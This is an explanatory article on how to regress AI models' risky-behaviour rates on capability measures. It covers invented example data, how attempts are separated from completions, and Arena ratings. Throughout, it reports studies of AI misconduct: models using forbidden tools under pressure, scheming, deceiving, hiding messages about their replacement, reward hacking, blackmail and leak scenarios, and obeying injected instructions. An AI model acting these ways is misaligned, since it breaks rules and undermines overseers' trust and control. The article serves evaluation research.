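# Choosing a measure of general capability for studies of how risky AI behaviour changes with capability

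## What it means to regress risky behaviour on capability

AI developers and outside researchers test language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, for risky behaviour, such as lying to a user, sabotaging work, carrying out a harmful request or breaking a rule in the instructions. They also test how capable the models are, using exams, programming jobs and other tasks that have a known right answer. Regressing risky behaviour on capability means plotting each model's capability on the horizontal axis of a chart and the frequency of its risky behaviour on the vertical axis, then fitting a line or curve through the points. A rising line means that the more capable models in the sample tend to misbehave more often.

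Most of the work in such a study goes into measuring risky behaviour, the vertical axis. Capability, the horizontal axis, has no natural unit, and researchers have used at least seven different quantities to measure it. The choice of measure can change whether risky behaviour appears to rise or fall with capability.

### The risky behaviour rate

An episode is one run of a test from start to finish. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how researchers set up episodes to test for misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what people intended. They give a model a goal and some tools or sensitive information, then add a complication such as a conflicting instruction, a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight. For example, a model sorting a manager's email might find a message recommending that it be replaced, which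 it could pass on or hide. A person, a fixed rule or a second language model then labels the episode as risky or not, based on the record.

One episode settles very little. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may bury the message on one run and deliver it on the next. Researchers therefore repeat the test. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study of models that exploit a faulty checker, puts the same nine problems to eight models in independent runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) pools three repetitions and divides the episodes with an "out-of-bounds" label by all the episodes included in the analysis. That share is the risky behaviour rate:

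$$\text{risky behaviour rate} = \frac{\text{episodes with the risky behaviour}}{\text{all episodes counted}}$$

A model that misbehaves in 60 of 200 episodes has an observed misbehaviour rate of 30%. This is an estimate of its long-run rate, and it becomes more precise with more episodes. If the episodes are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 36%. If the model misbehaves in 6 of 20 episodes, the observed rate is still 30%, but the interval widens to about 10% to 50%.

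A model has a separate rate of risky behaviour for each test condition. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, reports one rate under neutral conditions and another under conditions that induce deception, separately for different families of task. A claim that a model "deceives 30% of the time" therefore applies only to a particular set of scenarios.

### Propensity and capability

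A model's capability is what it is able to do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, treats propensity as much harder to measure, because an evaluator has to determine whether a model will actually misbehave when it gets the opportunity. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers are expected under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities when they identify risks.

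A risky behaviour rate is meant as a measure of propensity, but some capability usually leaks into it, because many kinds of misconduct take skill. To sabotage a program without leaving a trace, a model has to understand the program. As a rough approximation,

$$\text{rate} = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{does it} \mid \text{able})$$

where the first term is the share of episodes in which the model could pull the thing off and the second is its propensity. Take two models that each misbehave in 30% of the episodes where they are able to. If the weaker one is able in a fifth of the episodes and the stronger one in all of them, their rates are 6% and 30%. The line between them rises steeply although their propensities are identical.

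Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend), first designed its scenarios to test capability. It told models to pursue a goal at all costs, expecting the instruction to override whatever inclinations they had. Apollo later wrote in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) that the scenarios mix capability and inclination in a way that is "hard to disentangle". If one model schemes in 70% of episodes and another in 30%, the first may be better at scheming or just more willing to do it.

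### Five invented models

The example below uses five invented models, few enough that the arithmetic of the regression fits on one page. Each model went through 200 episodes and has two capability scores, one from an exam and one from a set of practical tasks. Both scores are in points with no upper limit.

| Model | Risky episodes | Rate | Exam score | Task score | Mean of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
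| A | 20 | 10% | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 20% | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 30% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 40% | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| E | 100 | 50% | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Ordinary linear regression finds the straight line that makes the squared vertical distances between the dots and the line as small as possible in total. With $x$ for the capability score, $y$ for the rate, and bars for averages, its slope is

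$$b = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2}$$

The average rate of risky behaviour is 30% and the average exam score is 60. For the exam, the top of the fraction is 500 and the bottom is 1,000, so the slope is +0.5. Each extra exam point goes with a rate half a percentage point higher. For the task score, the top is −500 and the slope is −0.5. Both slopes come from the same models and the same 1,000 episodes. From weakest to strongest, the exam orders the models B, A, E, D, C and the tasks order them E, B, D, A, C, and this difference is enough to reverse the trend. Averaging each model's two scores gives a slope of exactly zero.

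Two reasonable measures of capability can be moderately correlated and still give trends with opposite signs, provided that neither is very closely related to the behaviour. Here, model C ranks highest on both scores, and the scores are positively correlated across the five models.

A slope depends on the units of the score, so studies often report a correlation instead, a number between −1 and +1. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the dots follow a straight line. It divides the same sum of products by a term for the spread of both variables:

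$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

For the exam this is 500 divided by 1,000, or +0.5, and for the tasks −0.5. The Spearman correlation does the same calculation after replacing each score with the model's rank, so it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In the invented data the scores are evenly spaced, so both coefficients give the same answer. If model C had scored 180 on the exam instead of 80, it would still rank first and the Spearman correlation would stay at +0.5, but the Pearson correlation would drop to about +0.14. The gaps on most capability scales depend partly on how somebody built the scale, which is a good reason to look at both coefficients.

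Five models are also very few. Of the 120 possible ways to order them, 27 give a Spearman correlation of +0.5 or more with the rates, so chance alone would produce a trend this strong more than a fifth of the time. Running more episodes makes each model's rate more precise but adds no data points. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600,000 samples of model behaviour, but from only 23 models.

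### Why the line is often a curve

A straight line has an obvious defect when the thing on the vertical axis is a rate. The falling line in the example, extended to a model with a task score of 130, predicts a risky behaviour rate of −5%. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting an S-shaped curve that approaches 0% at one end and 100% at the other without reaching either:

$$P(\text{risky episode}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bx)}}$$

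Here $a$ sets the position of the curve and $b$ sets its direction and steepness. The curve is a straight line on the log-odds scale. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Each additional point of capability multiplies the odds by the constant factor $e^b$. Fitted to the invented task scores, the curve predicts a rate of about 7% for the model at 130, and each ten-point increase divides the odds of a risky episode by about 1.27. With the exam scores, each ten-point increase multiplies the odds by the same factor. The curve avoids the impossible prediction, but the direction of the relationship still depends on which scores are used.

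None of these methods shows that capability causes the behaviour. Developers change their safety training from one model to the next while capability goes up, so a slope across released models reflects both changes.

### What researchers have put on the horizontal axis

Published studies have used all of the following capability measures.

A preference rating scores models using people's votes. On the website LMArena, visitors pick the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a formula similar to chess's Elo system turns the votes into a score for each model. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) compares models' rates of risky behaviour with these scores.

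Knowledge tests are closer to a school exam. MMLU has multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores on the two.

Other researchers measure capability by a score on tasks similar to those in which the misconduct might occur. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), which looks for misconduct in emails between AI agents competing in business, ranks the models by the profit each makes when operating alone.

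A common factor is calculated from a battery, which is a set of benchmarks given to the same models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and a statistical procedure summarises that shared pattern as one number per model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) does this for a dozen benchmarks.

A stitched index also combines many benchmarks, but it can place models on one scale even if they were tested on different sets of benchmarks, as long as the sets overlap enough to link the models. The main example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It uses the logistic curve again, to relate a model's place on the index to its expected score on each benchmark. Järviniemi and colleagues use the ECI to check their main analysis.

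That main analysis relies on a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The evaluation organisation METR publishes these estimates.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so unlike the other measures, it doesn't measure what the model can do. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie under pressure, plots honesty against training compute.

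Two studies that use different capability measures may report opposite trends even if neither has made a mistake. A reader can't convert one slope into the other, because there is no fixed conversion between rating points and hours of human work. The studies also differ in the behaviour they test, the models they include and whether they report Pearson or Spearman correlations, so comparing their headline trends directly mixes the effects of all these differences.

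### Who relies on these trends

Forecasters want to know about models that do not exist yet. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts, from argument rather than a fitted line, that risk will climb quickly around the point when AI can replace large fractions of human cognitive labour. A regression is one way to look for early signs of such a climb, but the choice of measure matters most when extrapolating. For a future model that scores 90 points, lines fitted to the invented data predict a rate of 45% on the exam scale, 15% on the task scale and 30% on the average of the two.

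Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, partly because it schemed more than the earlier models Apollo had seen. Apollo later wrote that it was still unsure whether the advice had been right or too cautious. A trend line gives developers a finer comparison when they decide whether to release a model, because it shows the rate of misbehaviour to expect at that model's capability. But the expected rate depends on which test is used to measure capability. Model C in the table scores 80 on both tests and misbehaves in 30% of episodes. The exam line predicts 40%, so C looks safer than its capability would suggest. The task line predicts 20%, so C looks like a model to hold back.

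If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. A strong correlation with capability is therefore a warning about the benchmark, and Ren and colleagues ask designers to publish how closely their benchmark correlates with general capability. The figure will depend on which measure of capability the designer uses.

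## First step: fix the question and define the behaviour rate

Forecasters, developers deciding whether to release a model, and designers of safety benchmarks can all fit a line to the same models, but they need different things from the capability measure. Wang and colleagues apply the principle from educational testing that a score can be valid for one use and misleading for another. Anyone planning a study should therefore write down its purpose before picking a measure.

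### Four purposes

To forecast the behaviour rate of a future model, a researcher has to estimate where that model will fall on the capability scale. The measure therefore needs a past trend steady enough to extrapolate, and it has to leave room for higher scores. If today's best models score 95% on a test, a slightly better successor and a far better one will get nearly the same score. The forecaster does not need to know why the measure predicts the behaviour. A measure that partly tests the skills used in the misconduct may even predict better, as long as its relationship with the behaviour holds.

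To compare developers at equal capability, a score has to represent the same capability whichever company trained the model. Suppose the rate of risky behaviour rises by half a percentage point per exam point, and one developer's models gain ten exam points because the questions leaked into their training data. A line fitted to the relationship between score and behaviour then predicts a rate five percentage points too high for those models, so they look five points safer than equally capable rivals that behave identically. The developers' models also have to overlap in capability. Otherwise, the comparison requires extending one developer's line into a range where it has no models. This comparison doesn't depend on how the scale behaves beyond today's best models.

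The differences between developers can be large. Wang and colleagues tested about 40 models from 12 organisations in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among the more capable models, the share of decisions that avoided both ranged from 1% to 100%. They measured capability with two knowledge tests, so some of this spread may come from practical skills that the tests miss.

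Testing whether a safety benchmark measures anything beyond capability requires a broad capability measure that contains nothing resembling the safety benchmark. If the measure is too narrow, the capability it misses can be mistaken for safety. If it includes safety-like questions, even a distinctive benchmark will look redundant. The measure's units don't matter, because a rank correlation is enough. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths scores of two American college entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT, and their own capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. The 40% threshold is a judgement call, and falling below it doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since one that produced random numbers would do so easily.

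A claim that greater capability itself causes the behaviour depends more on the study's design than on the measure, because no measure can separate capability from the safety training that changes alongside it. An experimenter can change a model's capability while keeping everything else fixed, or keep the model fixed and change how much skill the behaviour requires. The measure only has to capture the skill that the claim is about, so it doesn't need to rank every model on the market.

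*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* includes a small experiment that varies how much skill risky behaviour requires while keeping the model the same. Seven models worked on simulated science and security tasks in which the normal tool had permanently failed but a risky tool, which the prompt warned against, still worked. The models had to supply the risky tool's parameters in one version of the tasks but not in the other. Removing that requirement raised use of the risky tool for five of the seven models in biology and four in chemistry, but lowered it for five in cybersecurity. If a lack of skill had been holding the models back, use should have risen in all three domains. But supplying parameters takes little skill, so the result has little bearing on misconduct that requires real expertise.

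### How capability gets into the rate

If the behaviour rate partly measures capability, the slope will be misleading no matter how good the capability measure is. The rate and the capability measure will be correlated by construction, because both measure some of the same skills.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 110 explicitly malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport by email, and several variants of each. Each task takes two to eight simulated tools. Grading relies mostly on hand-written checks of whether the agent called the right tools in the right order, emailed the right address and asked for the right thing. An agent's harm score is the share of checks it passes, averaged over tasks. Refusals are reported as a separate figure, not as part of the score. An agent that refuses passes no checks, and neither does one that tries to order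 the passport but gets nowhere. Wang and colleagues point out that a failed harmful attempt counts as safe.

This rule makes sense because Andriushchenko and colleagues wanted to test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. Some jailbreaks leave the model too incoherent to do any damage, and a score based on refusals alone would count those as successes for the attacker. Completed harm is the right measure for a study of what a misused agent could accomplish.

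As a measure of propensity, the same score makes weak models look safer than they are. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that, within a family of models, the more capable ones score higher if they do not refuse. In their logs, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to invent parameters and to call several tools at once when one needed another's result, while GPT-4o was more likely to take the steps in order. When Wang and colleagues reran the benchmark on 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the safest score and the second-lowest score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. We can't tell from the safety score alone how much of that result came from refusing and how much from failing at the tasks.

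When a study counts only successful attempts, the recorded rate is the attempt rate times the success rate. An invented example shows the size of this effect.

| Model | Episodes with an attempt | Attempts that succeed | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Strong | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Weak and more willing | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The weak and strong models attempt harm equally often, but their recorded rates are 16 percentage points apart. If they are 20 points apart on the capability measure, the line between them rises by 0.8 percentage points for every point of capability, entirely because of their difference in skill. With 200 episodes per model, the gap is already about 3.6 standard errors wide, and running more episodes would make it look more certain without correcting it. The recorded rates can also rank the models in the wrong order. The willing model in the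 bottom row attempts harm 1.5 times as often as the strong one, but its recorded rate is lower.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) found a gap between attempted and completed violations in a simulated bank with a $1,000 transfer limit. On requests that involved some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases and completed one in 41%. The figures come from separate runs, one in which the bank blocked violations and one in which it allowed them, so failed attempts may not explain the whole difference. Still, a study that recorded only completed violations would have reported half the rate of one that recorded attempts.

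Invalid outputs cause a similar problem. The InjecAgent benchmark tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the results its tools return. In Wang and colleagues' runs, Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid output on only 116 of 300 items. Its robustness to attack is 74% if invalid outputs count as safe, 32% if they are left out, and 12% if they count as successful attacks. For o3-mini, whose outputs were all valid, robustness is 87% under every rule. The share of valid outputs correlated at +0.55 with capability, so how a study counts invalid outputs can tilt the trend line in either direction.

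Higher capability can also lower the rate. A less capable agent may delete the wrong folder while tidying up, and an evaluator who looks only at the damage will record harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) separates these cases by checking the agent's written reasoning for signs that the harm was an intended goal. Without such a check, weak models' errors count as harmful episodes, which biases the slope towards more capable models appearing safer. The check is limited because the written reasoning may leave out what actually drove the action.

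### Separating willingness from skill

The most direct remedy is to label what the model did at the moment of choice instead of how the episode ended. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for phone-operating agents in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*. They took 700 moments from real app sessions when the next tap mattered, such as when a subscription page appears but the user only asked to download a song. In that case, stopping to ask the user is safe and tapping "subscribe" is unsafe. Anything else, such as scrolling or tapping a blank area, is labelled as doing nothing useful. The last column below, calculated from their results, excludes this third category and gives unsafe actions as a share of safe and unsafe actions combined.

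| Agent | Score on ordinary phone use | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Unsafe share when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 10.4% | 27.6% | 14.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7 | 14.2% | 26.6% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 7.9% | 34.2% | 12.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 34.8% | 49.3% | 68.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7 | 24.6% | 38.2% | 39.7% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7 | 28.5% | 54.1% | 62.1% |
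| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9 | 41.5% | 48.0% | 79.8% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 9.5% | 71.5% | 33.3% |

AutoGLM 9B ranks as the second-safest of the eight agents by the plain unsafe rate, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it does nothing useful at most of the risky moments, and when it does act, it picks the unsafe option more than twice as often as Gemini. Changing the denominator also doubles the strength of the Spearman correlation with ordinary phone skill, from −0.30 for the plain unsafe rate to −0.61 for the share in the last column. Eight agents are too few to tell either figure from chance at the usual 5% level.

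Leaving episodes out also makes agents harder to compare. AutoGLM took a relevant action at fewer than 200 of the 684 moments in the main analysis, and those were probably the simpler screens. Its 33.3% rate and Gemini's 14.3% rate therefore cover different sets of moments. Comparing two agents only on the moments where both acted would be fairer but would discard even more data.

A study can also keep every episode and report a measure of competence next to the rate. *SEAM* (2026), which tests agents that work through a computer's screen, reports both how often each agent took the harmful action and how much of the harmless work it finished. Five configurations of proprietary models took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of cases, compared with 17.5% or more for the other models, but most of the five also left much of the harmless work undone. Only GPT-6.1-sol at its low-effort setting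 was both safe and useful, taking the harmful action in 3.6% of cases and completing 83.6% of the harmless work.

AgentHarm allows a similar correction because every malicious task has a harmless twin on the same topic, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport. Dividing a model's recorded rate by its success rate on the twins gives a rough attempt rate. In the invented example, 20% divided by 0.5 and 36% divided by 0.9 both come to 40%, so the false trend disappears. The division assumes that a willing model is as good at the harmful task as at its twin. This was roughly true of GPT-4o, which after a jailbreak scored 84.2% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 89.9% on the harmless ones. Some of the shortfall may have been reluctance. In the logs, for example, GPT-4o accepts a task to write a tweet encouraging self-harm, then writes one discouraging it.

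The criminological study sets a separate capability reference for each of its three risks, based on how the same models performed the authorised behaviour. It reports these references alongside the behaviour rate and does not use them to exclude episodes from that rate.

- For falsified records, the reference is the share of episodes in which the model filled in the record faithfully when nothing prompted it to do otherwise. This was 94.5%, so the distortions that appeared under an alternative reporting rule were not a failure to understand the form.
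- For deliberately wrong answers, it is accuracy without the instruction to answer wrongly. The models got 79% to 89% of the hazardous questions right. When told to answer wrongly if a correct answer could help someone do harm, they lost 20 to 39 percentage points on those questions and less than 4 on harmless ones. A general loss of ability would have hit both.
- For use of a forbidden tool, it is the share of episodes in which the model tried the normal tool. The figure was above 89% for most combinations of model and scenario. It fell as low as 21% in cybersecurity, where three models often went straight to the risky tool, so a low reference is not always a sign of inability.

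References like these show that a model could have behaved properly, but not that it could have carried out the misconduct, which may take more or less skill. A regression across models needs evidence of both abilities. PropensityBench addresses this by pairing each forbidden tool with a permitted one that works the same way.

A study that compares a model before and after some treatment can include a simple check for lost capability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. Such training can also make the model less competent, and it may then give bad answers for that reason alone. The study therefore tests each model before and after training on science questions, arithmetic problems and instruction-following,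 and averages the three changes. It flags a result as possibly confounded if the average drops by more than five percentage points and misalignment rises. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and had the largest rise in misalignment of the eight models, so part of that rise may be due to lost competence. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much, but its misalignment rose far less, which suggests that lost competence is not the only cause.

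The alarm doesn't correct anything, its five-point threshold is arbitrary, and it misses some kinds of damage. After the extra training, Qwen3-8B gave coherent answers 26.5 percentage points less often, but its average on the three tests rose by a point.

The study's purpose determines which rate goes on the vertical axis. A forecast of how much damage future agents will do should use completed harm, because skill is part of the danger and 36% is therefore worse than 20%. A comparison of developers' safety training should use attempts. An audit of a safety benchmark has to use the benchmark's score as published, because that score is what it is auditing. A causal study needs attempts and successes separately, because capability might make a model more willing, more effective or both. Evaluators who count refusals, failed attempts, successful attempts and useless episodes separately can calculate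 whichever rate they need later.

### Whether different behaviours may share one rate

A study that tests lying, sabotage and compliance with harmful requests could average them into a single rate. Averaging gives more episodes per model and a single slope, but it makes sense only if the behaviours rise and fall together from model to model.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, checked this for eight safety benchmarks that use chat prompts. They tested 192 models and applied item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on one scale. "Ability" here means the tendency to give the answer the benchmark rewards, so a model that strictly refuses harmful requests has high ability on a test of such requests. They then looked for the smallest number of underlying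 factors that could explain the correlations among the eight abilities, using the 134 models with complete scores.

| Factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | Poor: error index of 0.32, where below 0.06 counts as close |
| Two | 69% | Short of the usual standard: fit index of 0.88, where 0.95 is acceptable |
| Three | 77% | Acceptable on the same index, at 0.97 |

The three factors are refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness have a correlation of 0.01, so how readily a model refuses is almost no help in predicting how truthful it is. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65.

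The number of factors is less certain than the table suggests. Some of the statistical criteria favour two, and the error index never reaches a close fit, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm result. The third factor rests mainly on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which both score answers by searching for set phrases, so part of what they share may be the scoring method. A benchmark's stated subject also doesn't reliably predict its group. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests that a model should refuse, but it groups with truthfulness.

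Averaging scores across benchmarks can cancel out a real pattern. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which score models on refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which scores models on answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that starts refusing more of both kinds of request gains on the first two and loses on the third.

Pooling different behaviours can also distort a slope. Suppose that, between the weakest and strongest models in a study, compliance with harmful requests falls from 40% to 20% while false answers rise from 20% to 40%. If the study has equal numbers of tests for the two behaviours, the pooled rate is 30% at both ends and the line is flat. If it has four tests of compliance and one of truthfulness, the pooled rate falls from 36% to 24%, which makes the more capable models look safer. Both results depend on how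 many tests of each kind the study includes.

Domingues and colleagues found something similar in 104 retrained models. Emergent misalignment is usually measured with a single score, the share of bad answers to eight standard questions. This score tracked the average change across eight behaviours well, with a correlation of 0.84, but it was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed substantially on at least one behaviour, most often deception.

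Evidence on agents is more limited, but it points the same way. Across 19 models in Wang and colleagues' study, safety on AgentHarm and robustness on InjecAgent correlated at −0.33. Models that resisted hidden instructions tended, if anything, to complete more of the harmful tasks they were openly given. Skill may explain some of this correlation, since an agent that can't use its tools looks safe on AgentHarm.

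Researchers should therefore run a separate regression for each behaviour. They can combine two tests of the same behaviour into one rate if the tests rank models almost identically, as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do. Running several regressions does raise the risk of a false positive. With five independent behaviours and no real trends, at least one slope will pass a 5% significance test about 23% of the time. Researchers can guard against this by naming the behaviour they care most about before they see the data.

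## Human preference ratings

After choosing a behaviour rate, researchers still need a capability score for every model. The easiest score to get is a preference rating, because the voting website LMArena publishes ratings for hundreds of models.

### How votes become a rating

LMArena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and now calls itself Arena. Its first version used chess's Elo system, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. The current version fits all the votes together with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a positive strength $s$ and assumes that

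$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}$$

A model with strength 3 should therefore win three-quarters of its votes against a model with strength 1. An Elo-type scale is logarithmic, with 400 points for each factor of ten in strength. On that scale the probability depends only on A's lead over B, $d$:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A 100-point lead gives 64% of the votes, because $10^{-0.25}$ is about 0.56 and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64. A 10-point lead gives 51% and a 400-point lead gives 91%. The formula is the same logistic curve as before, in different units.

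Only the differences between ratings mean anything, because adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. The formula can also compare two models that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, it predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C. According to Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, this works only if each model's votes are a fair sample, a chain of comparisons links all the models, and preferences are transitive. The last condition would fail if most people preferred A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its warmth, and no set of three ratings could then reproduce their choices. Even when all the conditions hold, the ratings measure the odds of winning votes and not capability, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*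 points out.

### Who votes, on what, and against which models

Anyone who visits Arena's site can vote, and voters write their own questions. The mix of questions can determine which of two models rates higher. Suppose model A wins 70% of votes against model B on programming questions and 40% on everything else. If half the questions are about programming, A wins 55% of votes overall and leads by about 35 rating points. If only a fifth are, A wins 46% and trails by about 28 points.

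Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons. This changed the mix of questions, adding longer and harder ones and more programming, and Arena warned that some existing scores would shift slightly. In the new votes, the answer on the left had an advantage, as did models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its regression to keep these effects out of the ratings.

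Style adjustment works the same way. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, introduced an adjustment for the length of an answer and for its headings, bold text and lists. In simplified form, the regression becomes

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}\,(R_A-R_B) + \sum_k \gamma_k\,(z_{A,k}-z_{B,k})$$

where $R$ is a model's rating, $z_k$ measures one feature of its answer's style and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. If people pick the longer of two equally good answers 57% of the time, a long-winded model gains about 50 points from length alone, and the length term takes them away again. The adjustment covers only the features in the formula, so a flattering or overconfident tone still counts. It may also remove some real quality, since a better answer is sometimes longer because it contains more.

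The pool of models matters because old models leave it, so a model that left in 2024 has never been compared with one released in 2026. Singh and colleagues examined 243 public models and found that Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of them without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had 47 entries. Arena says its regression reweights the votes to keep the scores unbiased however often it shows each model, but reweighting can't supply the missing comparisons.

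### PropensityBench

Sehwag and colleagues compared these ratings with risky behaviour in PropensityBench. Each test gives an AI agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one dangerous. For example, an agent that needs a server's logs could get them by forcing its way to higher access rights. The instructions forbid the dangerous tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool fails every time, with an error message that attributes the failure to the underlying system, not the agent's request. The forbidden tool works and needs no inputs, so calling it takes almost no skill. The rate of risky behaviour therefore depends less on ability than a count of completed crimes would.

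If the agent holds out, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure from increasingly senior people, ending with executives or board members. The messages use one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, offers of power, threats to the agent itself, and signs that nobody is checking. The agent has up to 12 turns before the first message and 12 more after each one, or 156 in all. Combining 979 scenarios with the six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI copying itself or acquiring resources. A single call to the forbidden tool counts as misbehaviour, and the final score is the average of the misbehaviour rates in the four domains.

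| Model | Developer | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Alibaba | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
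| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Alibaba | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

Pressure raised the average rate from 18.6% to 46.9%. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised it further, to 64.2%, although the warnings about the tool stayed the same. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain these rates, because when Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly, they said the tool was off limits more than 99% of the time. The test condition also changes the ranking. Gemini 2.0 Flash is among the safest models without pressure but the second-worst under full pressure.

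Sehwag and colleagues plotted the full-pressure scores against LMArena ratings and found a Pearson correlation of about 0.10. They describe this as a correlation between rating and risky behaviour in the plot's caption, but between rating and safety in the main text, so it isn't clear whether the line rises or falls slightly. Either way it is nearly flat, and they conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity.

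### What a flat line can hide

Twelve models are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.10 runs from about −0.50 to +0.64, so the data are consistent with a substantial fall, a substantial rise or no trend. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would fail to detect it about six times in ten. Both calculations treat the 12 models as independent, although models from the same developer usually share training methods.

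The developer alone accounts for about 71% of the variance in the full-pressure scores, compared with an average of about 36% if the 12 models were sorted at random into groups of the same sizes. Within developers, the trends differ. OpenAI's o3 misbehaves less than the older and smaller o3-mini, and Llama 3.1 70B less than Llama 3.1 8B, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has one of the highest ratings in the sample, misbehaves more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. One developer whose models have both high ratings and high rates of misbehaviour can flatten a downward trend among the other developers' models.

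The rating itself could also hide a trend. A model that tries hard to give people what they ask for may win votes, and it may also give in when a manager demands results. Suppose a rating reflects capability with a weight of 0.8 and eagerness to comply with a weight of 0.6, and the two traits are unrelated. If the behaviour rate correlates at −0.45 with capability and +0.6 with eagerness, its correlation with the rating is

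$$0.8 \times (-0.45) + 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0$$

The plot would be perfectly flat even though more capable models misbehave less.

The PropensityBench results for two models are enough to support a narrower conclusion, that a high rating does not guarantee safe behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both have high ratings, but Gemini used the forbidden tool in 79.0% of tests and Claude used it in 12.2%.

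### The case for ratings

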